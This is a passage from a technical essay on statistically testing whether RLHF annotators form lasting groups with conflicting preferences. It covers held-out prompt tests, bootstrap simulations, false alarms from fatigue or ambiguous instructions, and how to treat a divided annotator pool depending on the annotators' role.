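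A mixture of reward functions, like the one in EM-DPO, learns its own features. This makes it useful for prediction but a weak test for separate populations, because a neural network can fit a chance difference between two sets of people in many ways. The mixture weights must also depend on the annotator. If they depend only on the prompt, as in MiCRo, the components may represent kinds of question instead of kinds of people.

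The type model is the safest choice for a first check because the calibration set supplies the shared prompts it needs. Features can then help explain any groups it finds.

### Fitting the groups and testing them again

The analyst divides the 40 prompts into 20 for discovery and 20 held out, with both kinds of prompt in each half, and fits three models to the discovery prompts. The first model assumes that all annotators share one central ranking per prompt and one noise level. The second keeps the shared rankings but lets annotators differ in reliability. The third assumes two or more types of annotator, each with its own central rankings. The results are evidence of conflicting preferences only if the third model outperforms the second.

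A bootstrap then simulates 999 pools from the model with shared rankings and unequal reliability to show how large an advantage chance could produce. Each pool has to contain 120 annotators with all their answers, because treating the 2,400 rankings as independent would make the p-value too small.

The Borda criterion can help explore the same data. Joining a person's Borda scores for the 20 prompts gives a row of 80 scores, and TCA shows which people fall on the same side as the "nega" row. Choulakian developed the criterion for a single list of items, so his results may not hold for a joined table. The simulated pools show how many people would fall on the "nega" side through noise alone.

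Next, the analyst assigns each annotator to a type using only the discovery prompts. In the example with camps of 68% and 32%, this would misplace fewer than 1% of annotators if all 20 prompts divided the camps. If only five did, it would misplace about 7%, even if the analyst knew which five.

The main test uses the held-out prompts. If the groups persist, their average rankings should differ more on these prompts than they do when the analyst shuffles annotators between the groups. The test statistic should sum the squared differences between the groups' average rankings across prompts. The groups should also differ in which responses they prefer, not just in how consistently they rank them.

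The developer can also use the ordinary training data to check the division, by training one reward model on each group's single pairs, with equal numbers of labels, and seeing whether each model predicts its own group's held-out choices better than the other model does. If neither does, the division may matter only for the disputes chosen for the calibration set.

### False alarms and missed groups

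Fatigue can create a false group. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful judge sometimes wavers too, by an amount $\delta$, the person's two answers to a repeated question agree with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta(1-\delta).$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, an annotator who is careful 90% of the time agrees with their earlier answer on 86% of repeats, and one who is careful half the time does so on 70%. If every annotator sees the prompts in the same order, tiredness will also make the last prompts look more disputed. A random order for each person, shorter sessions, and repeats of both early and late prompts address this problem.

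Developers often check annotators against an expert instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test of this kind would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined, because so many comparisons were close. Having annotators repeat earlier comparisons avoids relying on an expert's taste, but ten repeats are too few to judge an individual. On one pair per prompt, the careful annotator above would match seven or fewer of ten earlier answers about 15% of the time, and the careless one would match seven on average.

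Annotators may also fall into groups because they read the instructions differently, which repeats do not reveal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that InstructGPT's labellers had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but were unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. A developer can test for this by giving clearer instructions to a random half of the annotators. If the groups disappear in that half, the original wording probably caused them.

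Annotators who consult the same chatbot may give nearly the same rankings, so they could look like a distinct population. Having annotators repeat some rankings might expose this if their answers are too consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled them, then did it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but changed many labels, and the changes followed a different pattern from those of language models. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from only one reader. A more direct approach is to have common chatbots rank the calibration responses, compare their rankings with each group's, and hold some sessions without outside tools. A close match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that annotators used AI, because some people's own rankings may resemble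 a chatbot's.

The check is most likely to miss small minorities. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about six members among 120 annotators, and a group of 1% would be absent from 30% of samples that size. Recruiting 400 people would raise the expected size of the 5% group to 20, but with the same total number of first-time rankings, each person could rank only 12 prompts instead of 40. If the group is linked to a recorded trait, the developer can recruit more people with that trait and adjust for the extra recruitment later. Otherwise, the developer can plant artificial groups of different sizes in the simulated pools to find the smallest one the check could detect, and should report that size with any negative result.

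### What a positive result justifies

If the groups recur on held-out prompts, favour different responses, and persist under clearer instructions, the developer can conclude that one reward model averages over lasting differences between these annotators, at least on prompts of this kind. The result does not show how common each group is among users, who may differ from the annotators, and it does not rule out a continuous range of tastes. It also does not settle what to do about the disagreement, which Saravanan and colleagues stress can come from different standards of evaluation as well as from different values.

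Coyne argues that how annotators should be treated depends on their role. They may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. The examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last column applies the argument to a divided pool of annotators.

| What annotators supply | Example | Response to a lasting division |
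|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement, extended to new cases | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Clearer instructions and more training for annotators |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | More weight for people with relevant expertise |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Keep the split instead of a majority label, and reweight the groups to match the community |
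| Authority to decide | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | A decision rule that the groups can accept as fair |

InstructGPT belongs mostly in the first row, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. That gave them good reason to select labellers who agreed with them. The same selection would defeat the purpose of a project meant to find out what the public thinks.

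Separate reward models make most sense where users can reasonably receive different answers, as with length or tone, but they are a poor solution to a dispute over a medication dose. A single project can involve several of these cases, so Coyne recommends collecting labels for each quality separately and treating them according to their purpose. The homogeneity check should also run separately for each quality, because otherwise a dispute over tone could look like a dispute over facts.

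The last row is the hardest because no statistical result can determine which rule to use. A developer could maximise the reward of the worst-off group, limit the largest regret, or follow the majority. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they have other chances to be in the majority. Linked labels can show whether the same people keep losing. A majority vote is easier to defend if different people lose on each prompt than if the same 32% lose every time.
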